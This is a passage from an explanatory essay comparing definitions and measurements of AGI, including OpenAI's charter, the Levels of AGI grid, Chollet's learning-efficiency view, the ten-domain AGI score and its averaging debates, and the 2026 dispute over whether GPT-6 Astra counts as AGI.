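OpenAI's 2018 charter also compares machines with people, but only at work, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is probably the best-known definition. One attraction is that an employer does not need a theory of intelligence to investigate whether a machine can do someone's job.

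Much of the charter's definition is open to interpretation, though. "Humans" could mean average people, people who do the job for a living, or the best in the profession. "Most" could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid. "Economically valuable work" seems to include plumbing and nursing, which would make robotics part of AGI, though many people who quote the charter talk as if it covered only work at a computer. The charter also doesn't specify a year. Work that machines do cheaply may stop being valuable, and people may move to new work that machines can't yet do, so a system could meet the definition for the jobs of 2018 but not for those of 2030.

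METR reserves the term AGI for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, including complex projects that last for months. This is narrower than definitions that include physical work such as plumbing, but stricter about quality and project length. METR also lists definitions based on economic effects, such as $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10% a year.

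In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Legg among them, proposed replacing the single line with a grid, in *Levels of AGI*. One side of the grid is generality. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The other side is performance, which has five levels above "no AI":

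| Level | Performance compared with people |
|---|---|
| Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues classed the ChatGPT of the time as "emerging AGI", so under their scheme a weak kind of AGI had already arrived. Aguilera Briones thinks performance-based definitions risk being this loose, because existing systems meet them trivially. The scheme addresses this by requiring anyone who asks whether a system is AGI to specify a level. In practice people ask without specifying one, and they usually mean "competent".

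Comparing a machine with skilled adults means, for translation from Finnish, comparing it with people who know Finnish. Genewein and colleagues say that their "median human-level" AGI is the same as competent AGI on the grid, but they also describe it as the median performance of today's humans. These two standards differ widely on specialised tasks, because the median human knows no Finnish and can't read an X-ray. A system could beat the median human at reading X-rays and still be useless to a hospital.

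The grid also leaves the list of tasks open and treats autonomy separately. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* lists the framework's five levels of autonomy, from a tool under full human control, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. A system that outperformed every human expert at everything but responded only when prompted would count on the grid as superhuman AGI used as a tool. It might not be AGI under OpenAI's charter, because it isn't highly autonomous.

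Anyone comparing AI with people has to specify how much help the people get. An accountant does better with a spreadsheet than with a pencil, so the human standard rises as tools improve. Genewein and colleagues describe the absurd extreme, in which humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it. They avoid this by taking today's individuals as the standard for AGI. Their standard for superintelligence is an imagined group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

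### Chollet: how efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, thinks definitions based on performance measure the wrong thing, because skill is only what the process of intelligence produces. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), his paper, instead defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience (what it has since learned from) and the difficulty of generalising.

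Chollet has good reason to draw this distinction, because a developer can make a system skilled at almost any task by building in enough knowledge or giving it enough practice, and the system may still be unable to do anything else. Suppose two systems keep accounts equally well, but one learned from 50 examples and the other needed 5 million. If they started with similar knowledge, the first is more intelligent by his definition. If its developer had written the rules of accounting into it, it would get much less credit for its skill. In outline, the formal version divides the difficulty of each generalisation by the sum of priors and experience, then averages over the tasks in the chosen scope.

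Legg and Hutter's formula has no such penalty for built-in knowledge. Leike and Hutter observe that if later rewards count for less in the formula, an agent can score well just by storing what AIXI would do for some number of initial steps. Such an agent is a clear example of skill without intelligence in Chollet's sense.

The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Legg and Hutter reject the idea that intelligence depends on using few resources, and point out that a smaller brain wouldn't make a rat with human learning abilities more intelligent than a human. This doesn't conflict with Chollet's definition, which concerns knowledge and experience rather than brain size. Legg and Hutter also give credit for learning quickly, since an agent that is slow to work out its environment collects less reward. But they don't consider where an agent's initial ability came from.

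Applying Chollet's definition strictly would require measuring the priors and experience of a model trained on a large part of the internet, and it's not clear how to do that. The ARC puzzles avoid this problem because they are easy for people but hard to solve by memory or brute force. According to Aguilera Briones, this makes an ordinary person facing an unfamiliar puzzle the standard of comparison, and the definition becomes hard to meet by adding more training data. He worries that the definition is also too narrow, because a benchmark built from one kind of abstract puzzle may measure only skill at that kind.

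*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a philosophical dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient learning is one way in which intelligence shows itself, but raises the more basic doubt that it is all people mean by the word. An elderly judge, for example, may learn new things slowly and still give wiser judgments than any colleague. Chollet allows that many definitions may be valid in different contexts and doesn't claim that his is the "one true" one.

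### An office worker that forgets everything

Suppose a company builds a system that does most office work as well as an experienced employee. It drafts contracts, keeps accounts, writes software and answers customer complaints. It can use whatever it reads or works out during a task, but it loses all of that when the task ends. If a manager explains that a client wants invoices in euros, the system will still send them in dollars the next day.

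| Definition | Is it AGI? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | No | It can't take part in most industrial or military operations |
| Legg and Hutter | No yes-or-no answer | The formula gives a score and sets no threshold |
| OpenAI's charter | Unclear | Whether physical work counts, and what "outperform" and "most" mean |
| *Levels of AGI* | Not on a strict reading | A general system should be able to learn new skills |
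| Genewein and colleagues | Probably | It matches people on most cognitive tasks, even if learning isn't one of them |
| METR | Probably not | Projects that last for months |
| Chollet | No yes-or-no answer | It learns during a task but keeps nothing afterwards |

The two DeepMind definitions differ here, although Genewein and colleagues treat them as equivalent. Under "most cognitive tasks", learning is one ability among many, and a system can fail at it and still pass overall. *Levels of AGI* treats learning as part of what makes a system general. The office worker does not fit well anywhere in its grid, because it is far too broad to count as narrow but lacks an ability that general systems are supposed to have.

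Whether a system counts as AGI under OpenAI's charter depends on how work is counted, which the charter doesn't specify. If office work earns 60% of all wages and a system outperforms people at 80% of it, the system outperforms people at 48% of paid work, which is just short of "most". Excluding physical work raises the figure to 80%. If the system only equals human workers but costs a tenth as much, whether it "outperforms" them depends on whether price is part of performance.

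Under a work-based definition, forgetting counts against the system only when it harms the work. It may make no difference in a task that takes an afternoon. On a six-month project, the system would start each day with no memory of the earlier work, which is why METR's longer projects are so demanding. A definition that scores memory separately, as the ten-domain test in the next section does, would give the system a lower score for forgetting even if every customer were satisfied.

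The company might try to fix the problem with a handbook in which staff write down each correction. If the system reads the handbook before every task, it will send the invoices in euros. People who count the handbook as part of the system will say that the system now learns on the job, especially if it writes the entries itself, while people who count only the model will say that it still learns nothing and is getting help. The harness raises the same problem, and none of the definitions specifies what counts as part of the system.

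The same uncertainty affects the two definitions that put the most emphasis on learning. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair comparison would be with a language model's architecture and training algorithm together, judged over a whole lifetime of learning, rather than with a model that has finished training. Chollet's definition raises a similar question, because the process that produced the office worker may have learned accountancy quite efficiently even though the office worker itself no longer learns anything that lasts. An ARC-AGI-3 game would not necessarily expose this weakness, since a player needs to remember the rules only until the session ends.

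*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines the efficiency of learning as the useful structure that a system gains divided by the energy it dissipates while gaining it. A system that has stopped learning has zero efficiency, but the paper adds that this is "not zero intelligence". What the system has already learned is a separate quantity. This seems the right way to describe the office worker, which has learned a great deal but is no longer learning. People who agree on this description can still disagree about whether to call the system AGI, but their disagreement is then about which word to use.

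### How the wording moves forecasts

Predictions of when AGI will arrive depend on how it is defined. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has two long-running questions about it. In late July 2026, its forecast for the first "weakly general AI" was August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters. Its forecast for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, based on about 1,900.

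The first question asks for a single system that can pass a form of the Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on a school mathematics exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The second asks for a longer and tougher Turing test, high marks on exam questions across many subjects, skill at programming problems, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions. Someone who expects robots to lag behind software could give the two questions dates several years apart without thinking the machines of 2028 will be any less clever.

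Both questions also ask when someone will have built, tested and announced such a system, so the predicted dates partly reflect whether forecasters expect anyone to bother testing a model on an old video game and a pronoun test when it is already used commercially to write software.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute used a much stricter definition, under which AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that surpassed the best lawyers, programmers and accountants but was only an average family therapist would therefore not qualify, although it would meet most readings of "most economically valuable work" that exclude physical jobs.

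In the Institute's survey in April and May 2026, the median expert gave 2050 as the date for AGI, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, gave 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100 and would be later without that assumption. The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most of its members will agree by 2100 that AGI exists. Together, these figures suggest a chance of about 40% by 2050 (half of 80%), though multiplying two medians gives only a rough estimate.

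The gap between 2032 and 2050 may reflect who was asked as well as how the question was worded. Metaculus users choose to take part, while the Institute recruited its experts, and the two groups may well disagree about how fast AI is improving. The smaller comparisons within each source are more informative. The Institute's two groups were three years apart when given the same definition, and similar crowds on Metaculus were four years apart when given different ones. Finding out how much of the remaining gap comes from the definition would require asking the same people both versions of the question.

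## Turning general intelligence into a score

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to end the dispute over the term by turning it into a score from 0% to 100%. The 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, so their agreement on a definition is notable. They define AGI as AI that at least equals a "well-educated adult" in the range of its mental abilities and its skill in each. The score leaves out physical skills. It also leaves out economic value, because a product like the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

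### From IQ tests to ten domains

The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which grew out of research that gave people many short tests and looked at which results rise and fall together. If people who do well at one kind of number puzzle also tend to do well at another, the two puzzles probably draw on a common ability. Researchers find such groups with a statistical method called factor analysis. CHC arranges abilities in three levels. The bottom level has dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a list of words, and the middle level has about 16 broad ones, such as working memory. The top level is a single general factor, *g*, because people who are strong in one broad ability tend to be fairly strong in the others.

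Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. One of them, Kevin McGrew, is a leading author on the theory, though they also direct readers to its critics. They turned its broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each.

| Domain | Example of what a system has to do | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get top marks in American school exams in subjects such as biology | 8 | 9 |
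| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind an unfamiliar pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film it has just watched | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recite a limerick it saw in an earlier session | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in a minute, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
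| Visual processing | Recognise objects, draw a diagram, find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over background noise | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a picture as quickly as a person does | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%.

Some points depend on exams or existing benchmarks, while a grader awards others by judging the system's answers to example tasks. Anyone can do the grading, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. Many of the points are all or nothing. For instance, a model taking a quiz without web search gets 4 points for factual accuracy if it makes up answers to fewer than 5% of the questions, and none otherwise. GPT-5 got none. A model that scores zero may therefore still have some of the ability being tested.

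To test long-term memory storage, the tester shows the system new information, such as a phone number, a short story or an invented cipher. The system then goes through the equivalent of 48 hours of other experience, or a week for some tasks, before the tester asks about the information in a new session with external tools switched off. Neither model scored any points. The forgetful office worker from the previous section would also fail, and its handbook of corrections probably wouldn't help, because a grader could reasonably treat it as an external tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that feeding a model a huge amount of text at once imitates memory but becomes expensive and eventually fails on work that takes weeks. People also rely on notebooks, but they can still form lasting memories without them.

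GPT-5's results varied even within domains. In reasoning, it got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know, but none for a card-sorting task in which the rule changes without warning. It could transcribe noisy speech as well as a person but got no marks for keeping a beat or judging which of two notes is higher.

The "well-educated adult" is hard to define because the standard differs between tests. For speed, a system has to match the average well-educated adult. Full marks on the pattern puzzles require reaching the 90th percentile of a human population, and full marks in calculus require handling functions of several variables. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, rather than someone who just has a degree. A literature professor who has forgotten her calculus and can't keep a beat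 would score below 100%. The researchers don't give a total for any real person, so it is difficult to say how far the standard is above a typical graduate.

In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% therefore describes a model from 2025, not current systems such as GPT-6 Astra.

### What a zero does to an average

The AGI score is an arithmetic mean, so failing completely in one domain costs a system at most 10 points. Other averages punish a weak domain more. The generalised mean covers a whole family of them:

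M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores as percentages, and the exponent p controls how far strong domains can make up for weak ones:

- At p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean.
- As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together.
- At p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is 10 divided by the sum of 1/s for every score.
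- As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

With two domains, scores of 90% and 10% have an arithmetic mean of 50%, a geometric mean of 30% and a harmonic mean of 18%. Two scores of 50% would have a mean of 50% by all three methods.

GPT-5's ten scores, as percentages, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. The next table changes only the zero, which is the score for memory storage.

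| Memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 57% | 39% | 9% |
| 10% | 58% | 49% | 37% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% | 49% |

A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, however high the other nine scores are. If the zero is for memory, a small improvement in that score raises both means greatly but barely changes the arithmetic mean.

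Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks the arithmetic mean flatters current systems. Reasoning depends on working memory, he argues, and learning depends on keeping what one has learned, so strength in mathematics can't make up for having no lasting memory. Since it isn't obvious which value of p is right, he averages over all those from −1 to 1:

Coherence score = ½ × ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

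This gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%, using the earlier version of GPT-5's domain scores, which total 58%. The later version gives GPT-5 about 23%. Fourati also applied the formula to newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but used their results on 17 benchmarks instead of the ten domains, so those figures aren't comparable with the ones above.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree with Fourati. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which is a good argument against their own choice of average. They also warn that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing each domain's score along with the total. If that system had full marks in the other nine domains, Fourati's formula would give it about 38%, which seems a better warning to a company that wants to put the system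 in charge of a long project.

Fourati's measure also has problems with scores at or near zero. Dividing by zero is impossible, so he replaces each zero with about a millionth of full marks. He reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but without this substitution it would be 0%. The coherence score is less sensitive to the substitution but very sensitive to real scores near zero. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory storage, its coherence score would rise from 23% to about 36%, even though it would still forget almost everything. Many of the points are all or nothing, so a slightly easier pass mark could cause a change this large.

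As outside support, Fourati notes that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because the score also depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles.

The result also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. When Fourati takes a geometric mean within auditory processing, GPT-5's score there falls from 60% to almost zero because of the points it lost on rhythm, music and speech sounds. He treats this as evidence that the published domain scores are inflated. But many capable people can't keep a beat, and a strict enough average would also put their auditory scores near zero.

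### Who chose the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally because they don't know which ones matter most in a machine. In people, a good score on reasoning puzzles predicts good scores on other tests. The researchers doubt this holds for AI, so they didn't give reasoning extra weight.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, replies that giving every ability equal weight is also a strong claim about their importance. He says a system that retains nothing can't build on its experience, while a slow one can still learn. He suggests weights that reflect how closely each ability is related to *g* in people, along with assumptions about which abilities the others depend on. His illustrative weights range from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed.

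These weights give GPT-5 64%, which is higher than its original score, because Reynolds's example gives memory storage a weight of only 7%. This is an odd result, since Reynolds thinks GPT-5 loses too few points for its lack of memory in the original score. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other abilities split the remaining 80% equally, GPT-5 would get 51%.

The choice of domains also affects the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues combine several of CHC's speed abilities into one domain, while they split memory into three. Reynolds treats storage and retrieval as two parts of a single CHC ability. Merging storage and retrieval into one domain and weighting the resulting nine domains equally would give GPT-5 a score of 61%.

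GPT-5 has full marks in two domains and none in another, so some choice of weights could produce any total from 0% to 100%. The moderate changes in weights above keep the total between 51% and 64%, but switching from an arithmetic to a geometric mean reduces it to zero. GPT-5's score therefore depends much more on the assumption that strengths can offset weaknesses than on the exact weights.

### Applying a human theory to machines

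A more basic worry is that CHC describes how people differ. Factor analysis can't detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree, because it works by analyzing differences between people. Almost all healthy adults can remember a conversation from yesterday and will give the same answer to an arithmetic problem when the people in it are renamed. A machine might fail at such things, and a theory built on human differences could easily have no category for the failure.

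Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by comparison with an educated adult, so a list of human abilities is a reasonable place to start, even if a machine's abilities are organised differently. Testers can find out whether a system can do a task without knowing how it does it. Aguilera Briones adds that psychologists fixed the list's structure in advance, so a developer can't quietly drop the domains in which its system does badly.

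This answer supports the choice of domains better than it supports the tests. An exam only samples what the examiner cares about. When a student passes a chemistry exam, teachers assume that she could have answered many similar questions, because in people those abilities usually go together. The assumption is riskier for a model that may have seen nearly identical questions in training. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore tell graders to rephrase questions and check for memorised answers. Still, as Aguilera Briones points out, CHC's independent origin is separate from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests to AI and weight them. Decades of research on human intelligence don't show that those decisions were right.

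Another objection is that people are uneven too. Someone may speak five languages and be hopeless at geometry. In CHC this unevenness has limits, since human abilities tend to correlate, and a healthy adult who was perfect at mathematics but formed no new memories, like GPT-5, would be very unusual. Illness and disability do produce extreme profiles, though. A blind historian who scored zero for visual processing would have a geometric mean of zero, yet a person can lack one domain entirely and still be generally intelligent, often because she has found other ways to do the same things. Fourati could reply that his measure is meant for machines, but he defends it partly by claiming that extreme imbalance goes with impairment in people.

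### The profile and the meaning of 100%

GPT-5's profile is useful even to someone who rejects the total score, because it shows which abilities the model lacked and how uneven progress had been. GPT-5 scored 57% to GPT-4's 27%, but none of the 30-point gain came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. Extrapolating from the two totals to predict when a model will reach 100% would therefore be a mistake, because some of the remaining points are for abilities that had shown no measured progress.

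Reynolds reasonably questions whether such a profile is stable, because the framework generally tests each ability once. If a model scored 70% for reasoning on Monday and 30% on similar problems on Tuesday, it would be unclear which score should count. He proposes retesting systems after delays and under altered conditions to check whether the same strengths and weaknesses appear. The memory tests already involve a delay, but they measure whether a system retains new information, not whether its reasoning stays consistent.

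Hendrycks and colleagues decided what a score of 100% means by selecting the tasks and setting the pass marks. Changing the weights or the type of average can't affect which systems reach 100%, as long as every domain has some weight, because ten scores of 100% average to 100% under every formula above. The researchers included judging musical notes, left out physical skills, and set the standard for several tests well above the average adult's level. Those choices are defensible, but no measurement required them. An employer who wants a system that can finish a six-month project could accept that a system scored 100% in every domain and still refuse to call it AGI until it had finished one.

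## Whether AGI has arrived

Some researchers think that AGI is already here and that people who deny it are asking for too much. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued for this view in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February. The four, who work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, had spent a year discussing the question. They wrote about the language models of early 2026, seven months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

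### The argument that it has

In outline, the argument has five steps:

1. A system is generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
2. Individual humans are generally intelligent, so general intelligence can't require anything that individual humans lack.
3. People recognise general intelligence in each other from behaviour, and the same kind of evidence should count for machines.
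4. Current language models provide at least as much of this evidence as people do.
5. Therefore, current language models are generally intelligent.

The definition in step 1 is informal. Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think that clear cases are enough to work with. In passages quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they give humans as a clear case of general intelligence and a pocket calculator as a clear case of something that lacks it, even though it is superhuman at sums.

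Step 2 rules out several common demands. As Erika Johnson explains in an account for the University of California, a generally intelligent system doesn't have to be perfect, because human experts make mistakes even in their own fields. It doesn't have to master every task, because nobody does. It also doesn't have to work like a human brain or surpass human abilities. Chen thinks people who demand superhuman abilities are confusing general intelligence with superintelligence.

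Step 3 relies on everyday reasoning. People conclude that a colleague understands her job from talking to her and watching her solve problems, without looking inside her head. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who rejects the argument, points out in the comments at Daily Nous that this is an inference to the best explanation. Someone who finds the street wet in the morning likewise infers that it rained, because rain explains the water better than the alternatives do.

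For step 4, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They hold that the best models reach the first two tiers and that few humans reach the third. For the first tier, Johnson cites a Turing test that other researchers at the university reported in March 2025. Judges judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the real humans.

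Steps 1 and 2 are not fully consistent. If "the cognitive tasks that a human can do" means everything that some human or other can do, then no individual is generally intelligent. If it means what a typical human can do, the olympiad medals are mostly irrelevant, since a typical human can't win one, and what matters is whether the models have gaps that typical humans don't. GPT-5 had such a gap when Hendrycks and colleagues tested it, because it formed no lasting memories. Under step 2, a model doesn't have to know everything, but healthy adults do form lasting memories. Chen and colleagues could fairly reply that a person with severe amnesia is still intelligent, but that changes the standard from typical people to unusual ones.

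### Their answers to objections

One common objection is that language models have no bodies. Chen and colleagues consider the demand for a body anthropocentric. They reply that people would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to them only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, finds the charge of anthropocentrism puzzling because Chen and colleagues' own definition compares machines with humans. If some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body, a system that can't do them doesn't meet that definition. Hawking is also a poor comparison for a system that has never had a body.

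They answer the objection that the models don't set their own goals by saying that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it only ever answered questions. Will Conner, also commenting at Daily Nous, thinks they haven't engaged with the reason for the objection. He describes a view on which general intelligence includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them as circumstances change, so an oracle may be intelligent without being generally intelligent. This dispute is about what "general" covers, since both sides could agree about what the models do when nobody prompts them.

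Critics also complain that the models make things up and learn slowly. Chen and colleagues reply to the first complaint that people have false memories too, and often assert them confidently. This shows that some error is compatible with intelligence, but the pattern of errors also matters. One reader at Daily Nous observes that a philosophy professor can usually say which questions she is likely to get wrong, and suspects that a language model can't. On slow learning, Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed one. That is true of chess, but Chollet would call the faster learner more intelligent, so the reply won't persuade anyone who accepts his definition.

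They also deny that the models lack a picture of the world. In their view, having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if things were different, such as what a cake would be like without eggs. Searle's Chinese room could answer that question too, so someone who agrees with Searle will reject this standard.

Maudlin makes a more general objection to step 3. In principle, an enormous look-up table could store a good answer to every possible question and have no intelligence at all, so good behaviour is not enough, and it matters where the behaviour came from. He compares this to buying fruit. A shopper can normally recognise a real apple at a glance, but if she learns that people have been making convincing fakes, she should look more closely. Engineers built language models to produce human-sounding text, so he thinks it is reasonable, and not biased, to ask for more evidence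 from a model than from a person.

A look-up table could behave intelligently without being intelligent, so behaviour can't guarantee intelligence. But an inference to the best explanation doesn't require a guarantee. Nobody thinks ChatGPT is a look-up table, which would have to be larger than the visible universe. The more serious rival explanation is that the models imitate patterns in human writing. Tests can help distinguish imitation from intelligence if they use problems that human writing doesn't already answer, which is one reason ARC-AGI-3 drew so much attention later in the year.

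Even if the argument is sound, its conclusion may be weaker than it looks. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and colleagues for treating "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same thing. Many people use "AGI" for something more demanding than an artificial system with general intelligence, though that is what the words literally mean. For example, a person of average intelligence wouldn't meet the standard in OpenAI's charter.

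### The reply from Marcus and his colleagues

Gary Marcus, Quattrociocchi and Capraro answered with a short response in *Nature* and a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, in Marcus's newsletter. In the longer version, they accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, which challenges step 1. They say the term originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that this meaning stayed broadly stable for years until some people weakened it.

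Past definitions of AGI varied more than Quattrociocchi and colleagues suggest. Gubrud's 1997 definition was about replacing people in industry and war, and OpenAI's 2018 charter was about paid work. Legg and Hutter, whom Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite as a source of the original standard, gave a formula with no threshold, so no system can fail to meet it. Still, Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that early researchers emphasized coping with unfamiliar situations, which a list of tasks that people already do well can easily leave out.

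Their second objection, to step 4, is that benchmarks isolate narrow skills and developers have a financial reason to train models on similar questions. The chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. In medical studies, models stayed accurate when key information was missing, which suggests they weren't using it, but became unreliable after small changes to the task. This objection is the strongest part of the reply, because the argument for AGI depends on the tests being good evidence. It is also a factual objection that better tests could answer, since a model that kept succeeding on new problems in unfamiliar formats would be much harder to dismiss.

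Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic evidence, including an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years and a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns. These figures are weak evidence about intelligence, because a company may take years to reorganise its work around a new tool, however capable it is. Chen and colleagues also treat profitability as a possible result of general intelligence, not as part of it.

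The third objection, like Maudlin's, is to step 3. Similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the birds succeeded even on pictures they had never seen. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent experiment, language models and human evaluators often gave the same final rating to a news source. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the humans tended to withhold judgement, while the models tended to give a confident verdict.

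Both examples support testing a wider range of behaviour, but they don't show that behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence. Further tests would soon reveal what the pigeons couldn't do, and the models' overconfidence was visible in their answers. There is also some tension in relying on Legg and Hutter here, since their formula scores an agent entirely by the rewards it earns, regardless of how it earns them.

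Finally, Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that the models of early 2026 had no persistent goals, struggled with long chains of work, and depended on people to set tasks and correct mistakes. Chen and colleagues don't think general intelligence requires independent goals, so only part of this counts against their view. The trouble with long work is a bigger problem for them, because people manage long projects all the time. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also discount the models' proofs of open mathematical problems because they think the proofs mostly recombine known techniques. But most human mathematicians do that too, and requiring more would set a standard close to the third tier.

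### What people said about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created. "I think it might be about this model," he said, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra qualified, but Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* quotes him as adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

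When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (*The New Stack*, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). He had also described AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing". Siegler concludes that the term has become marketing. TNW's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that Brockman told journalists Astra qualifies as AGI. That is a fair summary of his personal opinion, but it omits his hedging.

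In April, Brockman had still placed AGI in the future. He told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate over how far text models could go was settled: "it is going to go to AGI."

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less clear. On 30 August, a headline at the Japanese outlet Ledge.ai (2026) reported that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system it could call AGI by the end of the year. That suggests he didn't think Astra was AGI, though a headline is weak evidence of his exact words. He also called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

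Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was the most definite of the three, writing on social media on 7 September that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. But Business Standard notes that he had already said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, so Astra can't have been what first convinced him. OpenAI is also a major partner of Nvidia.

None of this was an official claim by OpenAI, whose launch materials, Business Standard points out, didn't formally declare AGI. On the launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and claimed that it "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that it scores too high for the benchmark to measure much further improvement. A reader can check the benchmark claim, but would need evidence about Astra's performance at work to check whether it meets the charter's definition of AGI.

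OpenAI did publish some evidence of that kind. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on automating work across several steps and applications. All three scores were higher than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's tables compare Astra with other models, not with people who do the work for a living. Both Tech Trenches and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* point out that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work was missing. Tech Trenches identifies it as GDPval, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, and adds that even a high score wouldn't prove AGI, because the tasks are much shorter than whole jobs.

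When the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its own version of GDPval, Astra ranked well below GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier rank, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. This makes it harder to argue that Astra is AGI under the charter's definition, though a worse rank on one test doesn't show that Astra is worse at work in general.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The evidence Brockman's listeners heard most about was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore the game, work out its rules, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many moves it needs. To set a standard, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level.

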